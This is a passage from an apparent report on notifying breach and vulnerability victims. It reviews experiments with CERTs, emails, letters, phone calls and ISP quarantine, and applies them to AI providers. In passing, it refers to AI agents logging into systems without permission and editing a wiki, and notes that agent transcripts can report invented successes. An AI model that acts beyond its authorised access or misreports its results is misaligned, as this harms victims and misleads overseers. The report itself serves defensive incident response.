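Intermediaries are easy to reach, as the table shows, but they often don't pass the message on. In the WordPress part of the 2016 website study, CERTs and similar bodies confirmed receipt for 86% of the sites on their lists, but someone opened the report for only 7%. The five largest hosting companies had 2,082 affected sites between them and opened none of the reports. Other hosts overreacted. Some site owners wrote to the researchers because their host had threatened to take their sites down unless they fixed the flaw quickly, and one host threatened to sue the university on the second day. An AI provider that reports a break-in to a victim's host also risks getting the victim's website shut down.

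Of the 20 national CERTs, 18 reacted to the message, but 10 of those never opened a report. Stock and colleagues think these ten probably forwarded nothing, since a CERT would normally check a stranger's claims before passing them on. Ops-T did far better, accounting for 36 of the 70 popular-site reports opened through this channel, but researchers outside that community could not have used it. The German CERT, which had dealt with the researchers' university before, seemed readier than others to forward the messages, so prior contact with the sender apparently matters.

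*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate experiment comparing CERTs with direct email, which Li's doctoral dissertation, *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (2019), describes in full. The experiment covered 45,770 industrial control systems exposed to the internet, 180,611 servers and routers with gaps in their firewalls, and 83,846 machines that attackers were using to flood other people's networks with traffic. The researchers sorted the machines by the abuse contact in the network's WHOIS record and randomly assigned the contacts to groups. They emailed some contacts directly and reported others' machines to national CERTs. For the rest of the notified contacts, they sent the list of machines to US-CERT, the American government's response team at the time, and asked it to inform its counterparts abroad.

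The control system and traffic flood experiments had control groups. For the firewall gaps, the researchers had to warn everyone before a related paper came out, so they compared the results with the machines' behaviour over the previous 25 days.

Detailed emails sent directly to contacts worked best for firewall gaps and industrial systems. Two days after the notices about firewall gaps, 9.8% of the contacts who had received a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% where a national CERT had received the report and 1.4% where US-CERT had. For industrial systems, the figures were 6.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%. After two weeks, the remediation rate among contacts who had received direct, detailed emails was 2.4 times the control group's for firewall gaps and three times the control group's for industrial systems. The best rate was still only 18%. No channel made a measurable difference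 to the machines used in traffic floods, whose operators had already had years of warnings.

The US-CERT group did no better than machines whose operators nobody had notified. Li and co-authors suspect that US-CERT never sent the list on, and one national CERT that should have heard from US-CERT told the researchers that it hadn't. Of the national CERTs that the researchers contacted directly, some evidently notified operators and others seem to have ignored the report, although most countries had too few affected machines to rank their CERTs with any confidence.

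These results don't show that CERTs are ineffective in general. Cetin and colleagues point to a 2014 campaign in which researchers worked with a CERT and the equipment maker Cisco, and the number of time servers open to abuse in traffic floods fell by 92% in under three months. The problem was getting a lot of publicity, so it's hard to know how much the notices contributed. But the researchers also had committed partners, whereas in the 2016 experiments CERTs mostly received an unrequested list from a university.

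Even a notice sent directly to a network's abuse contact often goes to an internet provider, which then has to find its own customer. In the experiment Li describes, a contact counted as having acted if it fixed at least one of its machines, and most contacts left others unfixed, perhaps because they had no control over them. Cetin and colleagues notified contacts at several levels about the same weakness. Network operators were the easiest to reach, but writing to nameserver operators led to more repairs. The researchers also wrote to domain owners, hoping that they, as paying customers, would press the nameserver operators to act. After 19 days, 10% to 12% of the servers in the groups notified this way were fixed, fewer than when the researchers wrote to the nameserver operators directly.

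### Detail, language and reminders

Li and co-authors also varied the message. Some contacts got a terse email, some got the same email with a link to a web page, and some got a long email explaining the problem and how to fix it. After two days, the long emails had produced about 55% more repairs than the terse ones, but the gap wasn't statistically significant and later narrowed. Fewer people who got the long email wrote back asking for more information. Of the 23 who did so across all the groups, 15 had received the terse email without a link and 3 had received the long one.

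Stock and colleagues got the opposite result in a small follow-up. After their main experiment, they emailed the full details to the still-vulnerable sites in the control group, whereas earlier recipients had had to fetch a report. The WordPress sites that got the full email were fixed less often. The researchers' best guess is that the extra links triggered spam filters or made readers suspicious. If so, the explanation itself probably did no harm, and a long message with few links may work better than a bare alert or one full of links.

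Another drawback of links is that most people don't follow them. Cetin and colleagues included a link in half of their notices to a website where recipients could safely test their own server. Between 7% and 15% of those who received the link visited the site. In the first campaign, almost 60% of the visitors had fixed the problem after 19 days, against about 10% of the others, but recipients who had the link did no better overall than those who didn't. The visitors probably already meant to act.

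Li and co-authors had native speakers translate notices about the firewall gaps into German and Dutch, and recipients of the translations fixed fewer machines than those who got the English version. Several explained that a message in their own language from an American university had looked like phishing. Each version went to between 29 and 72 contacts, so the result is tentative, but the explanation makes sense because people expect a foreign institution to write in English.

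The evidence on reminders is mixed. In the website study, each reminder brought a small rise in opened reports. Li and co-authors waited a month, then wrote again to half of the contacts who had received the long email and done nothing. They found no improvement over the half they left alone, so they advise writing only once. But the groups were small, with 92 to 202 contacts each, and the second message went to the same address as the first, so the experiment didn't test writing to a different person.

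### What has changed since 2018

All three experiments took place before registrars began hiding the owners of domain names. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and that month ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, adopted a temporary rule that let registrars withhold personal details from public WHOIS records. The rule's effect went well beyond Europeans. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* found that registrars and registries were withholding contact data for 57% of domains under generic endings such as .com. Including domains whose owners used a service to conceal their identity, 86.5% of registrants could not be identified through WHOIS, up from 24% before the change. Interisle estimates that the rule has let companies hide perhaps five times as much contact data as the law requires.

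In January 2025 ICANN stopped requiring registrars to run WHOIS, and they now publish registration data through RDAP, a newer system whose records are easier for programs to read. RDAP doesn't restore the missing details. A public lookup normally returns the domain, its dates and its registrar, but not the owner's name, phone number or email address, according to *Domain privacy after GDPR*, a help page from the registrar DNSimple. Stock and colleagues got their best WordPress results from a WHOIS dataset they bought for a million domains, but anyone repeating the experiment now would find few owners in such a dataset.

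Network records are kept separately from domain registration records and still list abuse contacts, so the sender more often has a working address for the hosting company than for the company it hosts.

Email has also become harder to send in bulk. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe how receiving systems now check several kinds of sender authentication and the sending server's reputation, while many universities rent their email from companies that limit how much each account can send. Email remains the most common way to notify people who run vulnerable systems, but they advise against using it on a large scale. They prefer the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for weaknesses and reports them to national CERTs, internet providers and anyone else who signs up and proves they own a domain or network address.

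Shadowserver may well be the better choice for a list of 100,000 machines, but the review's case for it is weak because it rests largely on one continuing campaign that had not yet produced a remediation rate. Shadowserver's direct reports also go to people who signed up for them, and Cetin and colleagues had already pointed out that operators who never set up a working email address are unlikely to register for any such warning service.

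Some of the review's other advice is useful at any scale, including consulting a national CERT early, sending email from a known organisation's domain, putting the background on a web page, and publishing a policy on how the sender handles such reports. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos also recommend keeping the first message brief, although long messages did better in Li's experiment. Contact details are so often wrong, they reason, that a full report may reach a stranger. A misdirected report about an unpatched server might help an attacker, and one about a break-in would reveal that a named organisation had been hacked and perhaps what the intruder took.

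### When there are only a few dozen victims

Telephoning the owners of 35,832 websites, at ten minutes each, would have taken one person about three years of full-time work. Spending two hours on each of the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI had notified by late September would take one person five weeks, and a small team could finish in days. A provider with so few organisations to notify can use every channel that researchers ruled out as too laborious in their experiments. It can look for a security.txt file or a vulnerability-reporting page, fill in a web form, ring the main switchboard and ask for whoever handles security incidents, and write to that person afterwards.

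Phoning has an advantage that the experiments were not designed to measure. An intruder may be reading the organisation's email, including the message announcing the intrusion. Calling a number from a public source avoids this and lets the provider confirm it has the right person before sending any details. It also resolves most of the conflict between short and long messages, because the provider can say on the phone that it has evidence of an intrusion, then send the long version to the person who agrees to receive it.

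The success rates don't apply to an AI provider notifying victims, because they are averages over thousands of sites, many of them small and barely maintained. An organisation with a security team is much easier to notify. A provider that has caught its own agent breaking in also has something more serious to report than a researcher who has found an outdated version of WordPress. The advice to write only once doesn't apply either, because it is based on second messages sent to the same address. A provider with only a few organisations to notify can try a different person the next day.

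Some of the lessons apply whether there is one victim or thousands. An automatic reply or a ticket number proves only that a computer accepted the message, and in the experiment Li describes, 530 of the 685 replies were automatic. A later section describes a notice that OpenAI sent to an inbox at Services Australia. A CERT's acknowledgement proves only that the CERT has the message, so a provider that uses one should ask whether it has told the victim and, if possible, write to the victim as well. An abuse mailbox may also be the wrong place, since its staff expect complaints about their own network attacking others. Two recipients in Li's experiment complained that the researchers had misused the abuse mailbox.

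A short list of victims can include some who have no security contact. For example, a high school teacher owns the chemistry wiki that OpenAI's agents are thought to have edited. The best way to reach such a person is probably through the site's contact page, then through the company that hosts it. When the victim is a supplier, there may also be several hundred downstream victims, which is too many to phone, and many of them have redacted domain records. The provider again has to rely on intermediaries to reach them.

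## What makes recipients act on a notice

A notice can reach the right person and still have no effect, because the person thinks it's a scam, doesn't understand it or has more urgent work. Researchers have tried to get more recipients to act by changing the wording, the sender and the medium. Measuring whether these changes work requires a control group and an adjustment for notices that were never delivered.

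### Measuring a campaign

In an invented example, researchers find 2,000 vulnerable systems, pick 1,000 at random and write to their operators. The other 1,000 form the control group. Of the 1,000 notices, 600 arrive. A month later, operators have fixed 270 of the notified systems and 90 of the control systems.

- Effect per notice sent = notified remediation rate − control remediation rate = 27% − 9% = 18 percentage points.
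- Effect per notice delivered = effect per notice sent ÷ share of notices delivered = 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 percentage points.

An undelivered notice can't cause a repair, so all 180 extra repairs the campaign produced must be among the 600 systems whose operators received a notice. Dividing 180 by 600 gives 30%.

Comparing only the 600 systems whose notices were delivered with the whole control group would overstate the notice's effect, as it did in the first campaign by Cetin and colleagues. Suppose operators with dead addresses neglect their systems and fix only 3% of them, or 12 out of 400. The other 258 repairs are then among the 600 systems whose notices were delivered, a rate of 43%, which is 34 points above the control group's 9%. But the control group includes neglected systems too. Its reachable operators fixed 78 of their 600 systems, or 13%, so the real gain is again 30 points.

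The figure of 18 measures the whole campaign, including its address list, while the figure of 30 measures the message's effect on people who receive it. The second figure matters more to a provider that telephones a few dozen victims, since the provider can reach nearly all of them.

With 1,000 systems in each group, chance would seldom shift the 18 points by more than about three, but with 30 in each group, it could shift them by nearly 20.

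### Four experiments on website owners

Most of the evidence on messages comes from four randomised experiments run between 2017 and 2019. All four concerned faults in websites, not break-ins.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), studied more than 24,000 sites that either ran a flawed version of WordPress or exposed a folder from which a stranger could rebuild the site's source code, and compared six versions of an email. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (2019), wrote to owners of sites with faulty settings for HTTPS, the encrypted connection between a browser and a website. Some owners got an email from a university, and others got a message through Google Search Console, a free service that owners join to receive Google's reports about their sites.

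Two experiments in Germany compared emails with letters. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) covered 1,359 operators who had left private files or details of their servers open to the public. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) covered 4,594 website owners who used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without a privacy setting that German data protection authorities consider compulsory.

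| Experiment | Fault | Fixed after a notice | Fixed in the control group | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues | Exposed source code | 24% | 13% | 6 weeks |
| Stock and colleagues | Flawed WordPress | 17% | 14% | 6 weeks |
| Zeng and colleagues | Faulty HTTPS settings | 7% to 34%, depending on the fault | Less than 10 points lower | 8 weeks |
| Maass and colleagues | Exposed files | 49% | 4% | 1 month |
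| Maass and colleagues | Analytics setting | 57% | 9% | 2 months |

The German results are much better, but not only because of the messages. Almost every German website must publish its owner's contact details, and the researchers copied these by hand instead of relying on WHOIS. Both faults were also easy to repair, with no risk of breaking the site. By contrast, the WordPress sites that still had the flaw were probably neglected, since WordPress has updated itself by default since 2013. Among owners who read the report, those who fixed the flaw had last changed their site's content 60 days earlier on average, compared with 115 days for those who didn't.

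### Wording and legal pressure

Small changes in wording have had very little effect. Zeng and colleagues wrote one version about the harm to a site's visitors and another about the technical fault, tried general and specific subject lines, and had Google translate messages into 39 languages. They found no significant difference in repairs. The translations did no harm, but German and Dutch emails from an American university did in the 2016 experiment that Li describes. The difference is probably because people expect Google to write in their own language. Remme, Volkamer and Herrmann tailored notices to 119 individual German sports and fitness blogs, but these did no better than generic ones.

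Describing what an attacker could do can backfire. In the exposed-files experiment, adding an attack scenario left the remediation rate for emails almost unchanged, at 40.4% against 39.3%, but cut the rate for letters from 64.3% to 51.9%. The researchers guessed that some readers may have felt pressured by the scenario, or decided from the fuller account that the risk was small.

Mentioning the law made recipients more likely to act. In the analytics experiment, some messages described the missing setting as a privacy problem, some said it broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and some added that the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. About a month later, before any reminder, 30% of owners who got the privacy version had acted, compared with 43% for the GDPR version, 50% for the version with the fine and 7% of the control group.

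The threat was credible because a German court had recently ruled against an owner over the same setting. Consequences can also make a notice unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues warned the owners of 665 sites that browsers would soon reject their security certificates, and did not warn 50 similar owners. By the end, about 88% of each group had replaced the certificates. Browser makers had already publicised the deadline, after which visitors would see a full-page warning. The control group was small, but the notices can't have had a big effect.

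An AI provider can't simply copy the legal message. A breach may trigger reporting duties, but these vary by country, and the provider may not know which apply. If the provider's own agent caused the breach, the recipient would probably see a warning about fines as intimidation. The provider can instead say neutrally that reporting deadlines may apply and suggest asking a lawyer.

### Sender, medium and reminders

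People often say they judge a notice by its sender, but whether they act on it is only loosely related to how much they trust the sender. In the analytics experiment, owners rated messages from a private individual as the least trustworthy. Yet before the reminders, 40% of the owners who received those messages fixed the problem, compared with 39% of those who heard from a university's computer scientists and 45% of those who heard from a university law group. The researchers suspect that owners were weighing whether the sender could make trouble for them. Owners also trusted Google's messages more than the university's (5.3 against 4.3 out of 7, in a survey that only 65 people answered), but Zeng and colleagues found that Google's messages led to at most slightly more repairs.

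Letters worked better than emails in both German experiments. In the exposed-files experiment, 59% of those who got a letter fixed everything, compared with 40% of those who got an email. The gap was smaller in the analytics experiment, at 60% against 49% after two months. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos quote 76.3% for letters and 33.9% for emails from the analytics experiment, but those are the best and worst results among 18 combinations. The best was a law group's letter that mentioned fines, and the worst was a computer science group's email about privacy.

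Much of the letters' advantage probably comes from more people seeing them. Among recipients who demonstrably read the exposed-files notices, 90% of letter readers and 85% of email readers fixed the fault. These were the most willing recipients, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Spam filters also keep some emails from being seen. Stock and colleagues put a tracked logo in one version of their email. It loaded for 10% of the exposed-code sites whose mail went to Google, compared with 45% for Microsoft and 37% for other mail companies.

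The same team then tried to reach people who had ignored every email. They drew a random sample of 970 unresponsive sites, assigned each to a channel, and found a usable contact for 364. They emailed 91 owners again, at addresses copied by hand from the sites, and none opened the report. They approached the other 273 by post, phone, web form or social media. Of these, 38 opened the report and 19 of those fixed the fault. The groups were too small to rank the channels other than email. The work took about 60 hours, and the team judged it too labor-intensive for thousands of sites. For a provider with a dozen unresponsive victims, the result suggests trying another channel after an email fails.

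Stock and colleagues sent two reminders about the exposed-code sites. The first led to more repairs, and the second led to none. In the analytics experiment, 30% of owners who had done nothing after a month acted within about three weeks of a reminder, compared with 2% of the remaining control group. Every notified group received a reminder, so a few of these owners may have been responding late to the original message. But most repairs came within ten days of a message, so the reminder probably caused most of them.

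### Why genuine notices look like fraud

It is reasonable for recipients to distrust security notices, which resemble phishing emails. Both arrive unasked from a stranger, announce a problem, urge the reader to act and often include a link. Recipients told Stock and colleagues that they had also dealt with people who looked for flaws and pestered them for payment, and with sales pitches disguised as security warnings. One wrote that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing".

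No single feature of a notice eliminates distrust. In the analytics survey, 46% of the 377 owners who explained why they trusted the notice mentioned the university, and 20% mentioned the lack of any demand for money or similar motive. Others found the same features suspicious. Twelve owners trusted the notice less because it was a letter, and one asked, "Why would anyone even bother to send a letter?" Both surveys probably understate distrust, because people who thought the notice was a fraud were unlikely to answer a questionnaire from the same sender.

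Some people believe a notice and still do nothing. *Why do Internet Devices Remain Vulnerable?* (Bondar, Assal and Abdou, 2023) surveyed 89 administrators of systems that appeared to have known flaws. Of the 41 who already knew about the flaw, 15 had not tried to fix it. The administrators most often rated fear of breaking other software as an important obstacle, followed by dependence on outside companies. An organisation that has suffered a break-in has more reason to act, but it may face the same obstacles. For example, a shop whose website runs on a contractor's server can't change the server's passwords itself.

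### Proving who sent the notice

Digitally signing notices did not make recipients more likely to act in a study by Stock and colleagues. Among sites with exposed code, 22.5% were fixed when the owners received a signed email, compared with 25.8% when they received the same text unsigned. A signature proves that nobody forged the sender's address, but it doesn't show a reader who has never heard of the sender whether the sender is honest.

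Recipients preferred to look up the sender themselves. The exposed-files notices gave no phone number, but nine recipients found one and called, often because they mistrusted the message. One went through the university's switchboard and several other people before reaching the right researcher. In the analytics experiment, 32 owners asked whether the notice was real, often using contact details they had found themselves.

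An AI provider can make its notice easier to verify by writing from its usual domain, naming a real employee, and giving the case a reference number. It can ask the recipient to call the main number on its website, rather than any number in the message, and quote the reference. Switchboard staff need to know about the case, or they will tell careful recipients who call that the provider knows nothing about it. A public page explaining why the provider contacts strangers, and what it will never ask them for, would answer the first question recipients have when they search online. Nobody has run a controlled trial of these measures, but they match what wary recipients did without any help.

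A provider should also promise never to ask for a password. Some owners in the analytics experiment offered the researchers logins to their servers to make the repair. A criminal who copied a provider's notice could get the same offers.

### How much to say in an email

A notice needs enough evidence to convince its recipient, but a stranger or the intruder may read the email instead.

Keeping the evidence behind a link protects it, but loses readers at each step. Stock and colleagues could track these losses in the group whose email contained the logo. Somebody is known to have opened the email at 490 of 1,548 exposed-code sites, and at 129 of those somebody went on to the full report. Of those 129 sites, 96 (74%) were later fixed, compared with 24% of the sites where people opened the email but never saw the report. Some of that gap reflects how motivated the readers already were. But several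 survey respondents said that a link alone made them suspect phishing, and one wrote, "I wouldn't have acted if there wasn't something verifiable inside".

One version of the notice left out both the link and the details, and asked only for the address of the person who handled security problems. The largest share of people, 13%, requested the report after getting this version, but only 20% of the exposed-code sites that were sent it were fixed, the lowest rate among the six versions.

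A notice should include details that the recipient can check but that wouldn't help a stranger break in. The time of an unauthorised login, the name of the affected server and the intruder's network address let an administrator find the event in the logs. A misdirected message would still reveal the intrusion. Stolen passwords, copies of data and the method of entry can wait until the provider has confirmed by phone whom it is talking to.

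If the victim keeps no logs, this evidence is useless, but the provider can offer something only the victim would recognise, such as the name of a file the agent opened. That reveals more, so it is better done by phone.

### The contents of a good notice

All the experiments above concern faults in websites, so none directly tests a notice about an AI-enabled break-in. The table lists what such a notice could contain and the best available support for each item.

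| Content | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sender's name, job and organisation, and a way to confirm them that doesn't rely on the message | In surveys by Stock and colleagues and Maass and colleagues, recipients said they judged or checked the sender. No trial has tested a confirmation procedure. |
| What happened, and whether the provider's own agent or a customer did it | A quarter of owners who explained their trust to Maass and colleagues credited a correct and detailed explanation. There is no evidence on AI cases. |
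| A fact to look up in the logs: the system, the time with its time zone, the network address | Survey comments to Stock and colleagues, and the better results of detailed emails in the 2016 experiment that Li describes |
| How sure the provider is, and what its records leave out | None. The reason for including it is that transcripts can contain invented successes. |
| The most urgent step, in words the recipient can forward | In the survey by Maass and colleagues, 44% of owners who had fixed the fault had passed it to a colleague or contractor. |
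| A request to keep all logs | None. The logs may be the only independent record of what the agent did. |
| What the provider has done: stopped the agent or closed the account, and secured any copied data | None |
| A statement that the provider wants no money, password or access | A fifth of owners who explained their trust to Maass and colleagues mentioned the absence of such motives. |
| A person to call, who can supply the full evidence | 204 owners asked Maass and colleagues for help or for a check of their repair. |
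| A neutral line about possible legal deadlines | Legal wording raised remediation in Germany, where the owners themselves were breaking the rule. There is no evidence for breach victims. |
| Whom else the provider has told, and when it will publish | None |

The first message can't hold all of this without becoming hard to read. In *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites, the researchers advise fitting the content to the recipient. A hospital's security team may want network addresses and times at once, while the teacher who runs a wiki needs to know whether to change a password. An invented first email to a small company might read:

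> I lead security investigations at [company]. On 3 March, between 14:05 and 14:20 UTC, one of our AI agents logged in to your booking server without permission, from a network address ending in 44. Your logs should show the login. We have stopped the agent. We are confident it got in, but we don't yet know whether it copied any records. Please change the server's administrator password today, and keep your logs. If a contractor runs the server, please forward this message to them. We will not ask you for money, passwords or access. To check that this email is genuine, call the main number on our website and quote case 1182. I can then send you the full record in whatever way suits you.

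The email leaves out legal deadlines, publication plans and the names of anyone else the provider has told. The investigator can cover these in the call. If nobody calls by the next day, the investigator should phone the company instead of resending the email.

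## Notifying those who have already been breached

A few studies have followed people who learned that their systems had been compromised. These studies cover hacked websites and infected home devices, not the company networks that AI agents and their users have broken into, but they are the closest evidence available.

### Hacked websites

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment on websites that were spreading malware, using two months of reports submitted to the anti-malware organisation StopBadware in 2011. Some of the people responsible for the sites got a detailed notice of the compromise, some got a notice with hardly any detail, and the rest got none. Within a day, 32% of the sites in the detailed-notice group were clean, compared with 13% in the group that got no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. The notice with little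 detail had about the same effect as no notice, and a second notice from another source didn't help.

In *Remedying Web Hijacking*, Li, Ho and colleagues had only 53 sites in the detailed group and 45 in the control group. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points between groups this small, so the 17-point gap after 16 days is weak evidence. The gap after one day is harder to attribute to chance.

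Li and colleagues did a far larger study at Google, covering 760,935 website hijackings between July 2014 and June 2015. It had no true control group, because Google always shows some kind of warning about a site it knows to be hacked. If the site could infect visitors' computers, browsers showed a warning page, and Google labelled the site in its search results and emailed the domain's WHOIS contact. If hackers were using the site for scams or to manipulate search rankings, Google only labelled it. Owners who had registered with Search Console could also get a direct message with examples of the infected pages and tips for repairing them.

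| | Sites that infected visitors | Sites used for scams and search spam |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned, with general warnings only | 54.6% | 43.4% |
| Cleaned, with a direct message as well | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| Median time to clean, general warnings only | 8 days | 18 days |
| Median time to clean, with a direct message | 3 days | 7 days |
| Hacked again within 30 days of cleaning | 6.0% | 22.3% |

The times cover only sites that their owners eventually cleaned, and the first column includes only those whose owners asked Google to check the repair.

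Owners who register with Search Console may be more careful than others. Li and colleagues could test this because some of Google's detection programs weren't connected to Search Console, so some registered owners got no message. After two weeks, these owners had cleaned about four percentage points more of their sites than unregistered owners had, a small difference compared with the effect of a message.

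Most victims had no such channel, since only 22% of the scam and spam cases and 32% of the others involved a registered owner. At the end of the study, 40.5% of all the sites were still hacked, half of them for more than four months. Google's summary of the study, *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites*, urged owners to sign up for security notices through Google Analytics as well.

Within 30 days, hackers returned to 12% of the sites that owners had cleaned, and more than a fifth of the returns to scam and spam sites came within a day. Li and colleagues think that many owners removed the visible damage but not its cause, for example by leaving a backdoor (a hidden way back in) or an old password in place. Experience didn't reliably help owners recover faster, as 53% of the sites that hackers hit repeatedly tended to take longer each time and 36% tended to take less time.

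Owners had the most trouble with hacks that redirected visitors to another site. Only 12% of these sites recovered within 60 days, possibly because the hackers hid the redirect from the owner. In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (2026), Hennig, Veit and colleagues studied this kind of hack in Germany. An infected site works normally for people who type in its address but sends some who arrive from a search engine to a fake pharmacy. Between April 2022 and November 2023, the researchers and their partners emailed the owners of 581 hacked sites and did not notify the owners of 205 others.

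The email came from a university, the site's hosting company or the German government's CERT. Some versions warned that the site's reputation would suffer or that the host might block it. Neither the choice of sender nor the added warning made a significant difference. During the 56 days of monitoring, notified sites stayed hacked for an average of 40 to 42 days, compared with 52 for the control group. The groups weren't entirely random, because each host wrote to its own customers and the researchers always notified schools, hospitals and law firms.

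Eight weeks after the first email, and despite a reminder, 58% of the notified sites were still hacked. The share no longer hacked, 42%, is close to the 40% and 49% results for emails in the two earlier German experiments, in which the researchers collected addresses in the same way. So German site owners seem to have been no more responsive to news of a break-in than to news of a fault, though a hack is harder to repair.

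Hennig and colleagues then telephoned owners who hadn't fixed their sites and interviewed 42 of them. Fourteen had missed the email or couldn't remember getting it. Eleven had thought it was spam, and nine hadn't thought the hack important enough to deal with immediately. One of the nine thought paying a programmer to search for the fault would cost more than a new website. Eleven believed the problem was already solved, although the researchers' monitoring showed it wasn't.

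### Cutting off the customer

An internet provider can make its notice almost impossible to miss by quarantining the customer in a walled garden. In the trial mentioned earlier, from *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem. The trial covered 1,688 customers of one European provider, all with devices that strangers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. The provider sent notices about these devices once a week and could quarantine only 100 customers at a time, so whether a customer was quarantined, emailed or not notified was largely a matter of chance.

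Of the customers who were not notified, 53% also disappeared from the scans. That figure overstates how many fixed their devices. Almost 30% of them had appeared in the scans only once, perhaps because someone had briefly connected a laptop to a different network. The researchers also couldn't follow unnotified customers whose network address changed, so their devices looked as if they had been fixed. The benefit of quarantine was therefore probably greater than the 34 percentage points between 87% and 53%.

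*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested the same approach on customers whose cameras, routers and storage drives were infected with Mirai, malware that spreads between household devices. The study randomly assigned customers to the three groups. The earlier *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,208 customers whom a provider had quarantined for various infections, but it had no comparison group.

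| Study | Problem | Quarantined | Email only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Çetin and colleagues | Devices open to misuse | 87% fixed | 75% | 53% |
| Çetin and colleagues | Devices infected with Mirai | 92% clean after 14 days | 77% | 74% |
| Çetin and colleagues | Various infections | 69% clean after one quarantine | – | – |

Emailing customers about their infected devices worked no better than not notifying them. Each group had only about 40 customers, so the three-point difference between them is not meaningful. When the researchers phoned customers afterwards, only 8 of the 16 who had been emailed remembered being notified, compared with all 18 who had been quarantined in the version of the walled garden tested in the trial. Quarantine also worked faster, with half of the infections gone within 26 hours, compared with 66 hours for customers who were not notified.

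Customers could end their own quarantine, even if they had not fixed the problem, by filling in a form about what they had done. They lost that option only after two quarantines within a month. In the study of devices open to misuse, 86% of customers who released themselves had fixed the problem, compared with 90% of those whom staff released. Being cut off seems to have done more to get customers to fix the problem than staff checks did.

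Quarantine can harm customers. The walled garden let people reach only 41 approved websites, such as webmail, online banking and antivirus tools. Some of the customers in the 2018 study were running shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic on a home connection. Card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close until they were back online. About 10% of the quarantined customers complained and 3% threatened to change provider. Staff could make exceptions, and did so for ransomware victims because they already knew about the attack and might need the internet to recover their files.

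Some people also had reasons not to comply. Of the customers notified about devices open to misuse, 16% didn't want to change their settings. One argued that he would no longer be able to check his security camera while he was out, which would make his house less safe. A repeated quarantine was less likely to work than the first, probably because the remaining customers were unwilling or unable to fix the device.

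### What a victim has to do

Removing the redirect from a hacked website or the malware from a camera is only part of recovering from a break-in. After an intruder enters its network, an organisation has four jobs to do, and the order matters.

An organization that has already been breached has to remove the intruder. An update closes the hole the intruder came through but doesn't delete any accounts or hidden programs the intruder has added since. The AI provider's log can help the organization find these if it contains the commands that created them.

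The victim has to change every password and key that the intruder used or could have read. If the victim creates new ones on a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder can steal those too. But leaving stolen credentials in use until the whole network is clean gives the intruder more time. It is usually safest to cancel the stolen credentials immediately and create replacements on a machine known to be clean.

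A victim has to preserve evidence, which conflicts with the urge to clean up. The Mirai malware is an extreme case because it normally runs only in a device's memory. When Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in their laboratory and then restarted them, the malware stopped running on all seven, and its file survived on only one. On the other six, restarting removed the infection and most of its traces. The website owner who preferred building a new site to looking for the fault would also have lost the means of finding out how the hackers got in. A victim should therefore copy its logs, and if possible the affected disks, before it wipes or rebuilds anything. The provider should also keep its own records of the incident.

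Finally, the victim has to warn the people whose data the intruder took, so it needs to know who they are. If it has few logs, the provider's record of the files an agent opened may be the best list available. A clinic may need to write to its patients, while the owner of a small wiki may only need to tell two moderators to change their passwords. Later sections cover the legal duties.

Even well-informed victims often take days to clean up. Among website owners who got Google's direct message and cleaned their sites, half took more than three days or more than a week, depending on the kind of hack. The intruder in the Hugging Face case needed only four and a half days. If an intruder is still inside the network, the first request in the notice should be a step the victim can take within the hour, such as disabling one account.

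### Why a scan can't confirm recovery

Most figures in these studies come from observing systems externally. Google's programs revisited hacked pages to see whether the harmful content was still there. Hennig and colleagues checked each site every six hours by imitating a click on a search result, and counted the site as clean if, for example, the page was gone or the domain no longer worked. The Mirai researchers watched for infected devices trying to spread the malware.

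All these methods detect signs of a compromise, which can disappear while the intruder still has access. A hacker needs write access to a site's files to plant a redirect, and an owner who deletes the redirect hasn't necessarily removed that access. The share of owners who fully recovered is therefore at most Hennig and colleagues' 42%. An infected device can also go undetected because someone has switched it off. The Mirai researchers therefore watched for another 21 days and counted customers as still infected if their devices reappeared, which happened for 15% of all the customers they tracked.

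When the researchers cleaned their laboratory devices and put them back online without fixing the underlying weakness, Mirai reinfected most of them within an hour. Yet only 5 of 97 quarantined customers showed signs of reinfection over the following five months. Neither the researchers nor the customers' own accounts could explain the difference, since about a third of those in quarantine had run antivirus software on their computers, which doesn't remove malware from a camera.

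A scan is even less useful for the intrusions that AI providers report. Outsiders can spot hacked websites and Mirai devices because attackers use them against other people, but an intruder who copies a company's files may leave nothing for a scanner to find, before or after the clean-up. The table shows what remains visible for each job.

| Job | What an outsider can see | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
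| Remove the intruder | Whether harmful pages or traffic have stopped | The victim, or investigators working on its systems |
| Change stolen credentials | Nothing, without trying to log in | The service that issued them |
| Preserve evidence | Nothing | The victim |
| Warn the people affected | A public announcement, if there is one | The victim, or the people themselves |

A provider shouldn't test a stolen password itself, because that would be another unauthorised login. It can ask the service that issued the password whether it still works, and ask the victim specific questions, such as "Have you disabled the account that the intruder created at 14:12?" Victims are less likely to answer that wrongly than "Have you fixed it?", to which the eleven German owners who wrongly believed that their sites were clean would have said yes.

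### What a provider can force

An AI provider can do something similar to a walled garden only for its own customers. If an attacker is using a stolen API key, the provider that issued it can cancel it, and the owner's software will stop working until someone installs a new key. This stops the attacker from using the key and is hard for the owner to ignore. But it has the same drawback as quarantine, because a clinic whose booking system depends on the key can't take bookings until the key is replaced.

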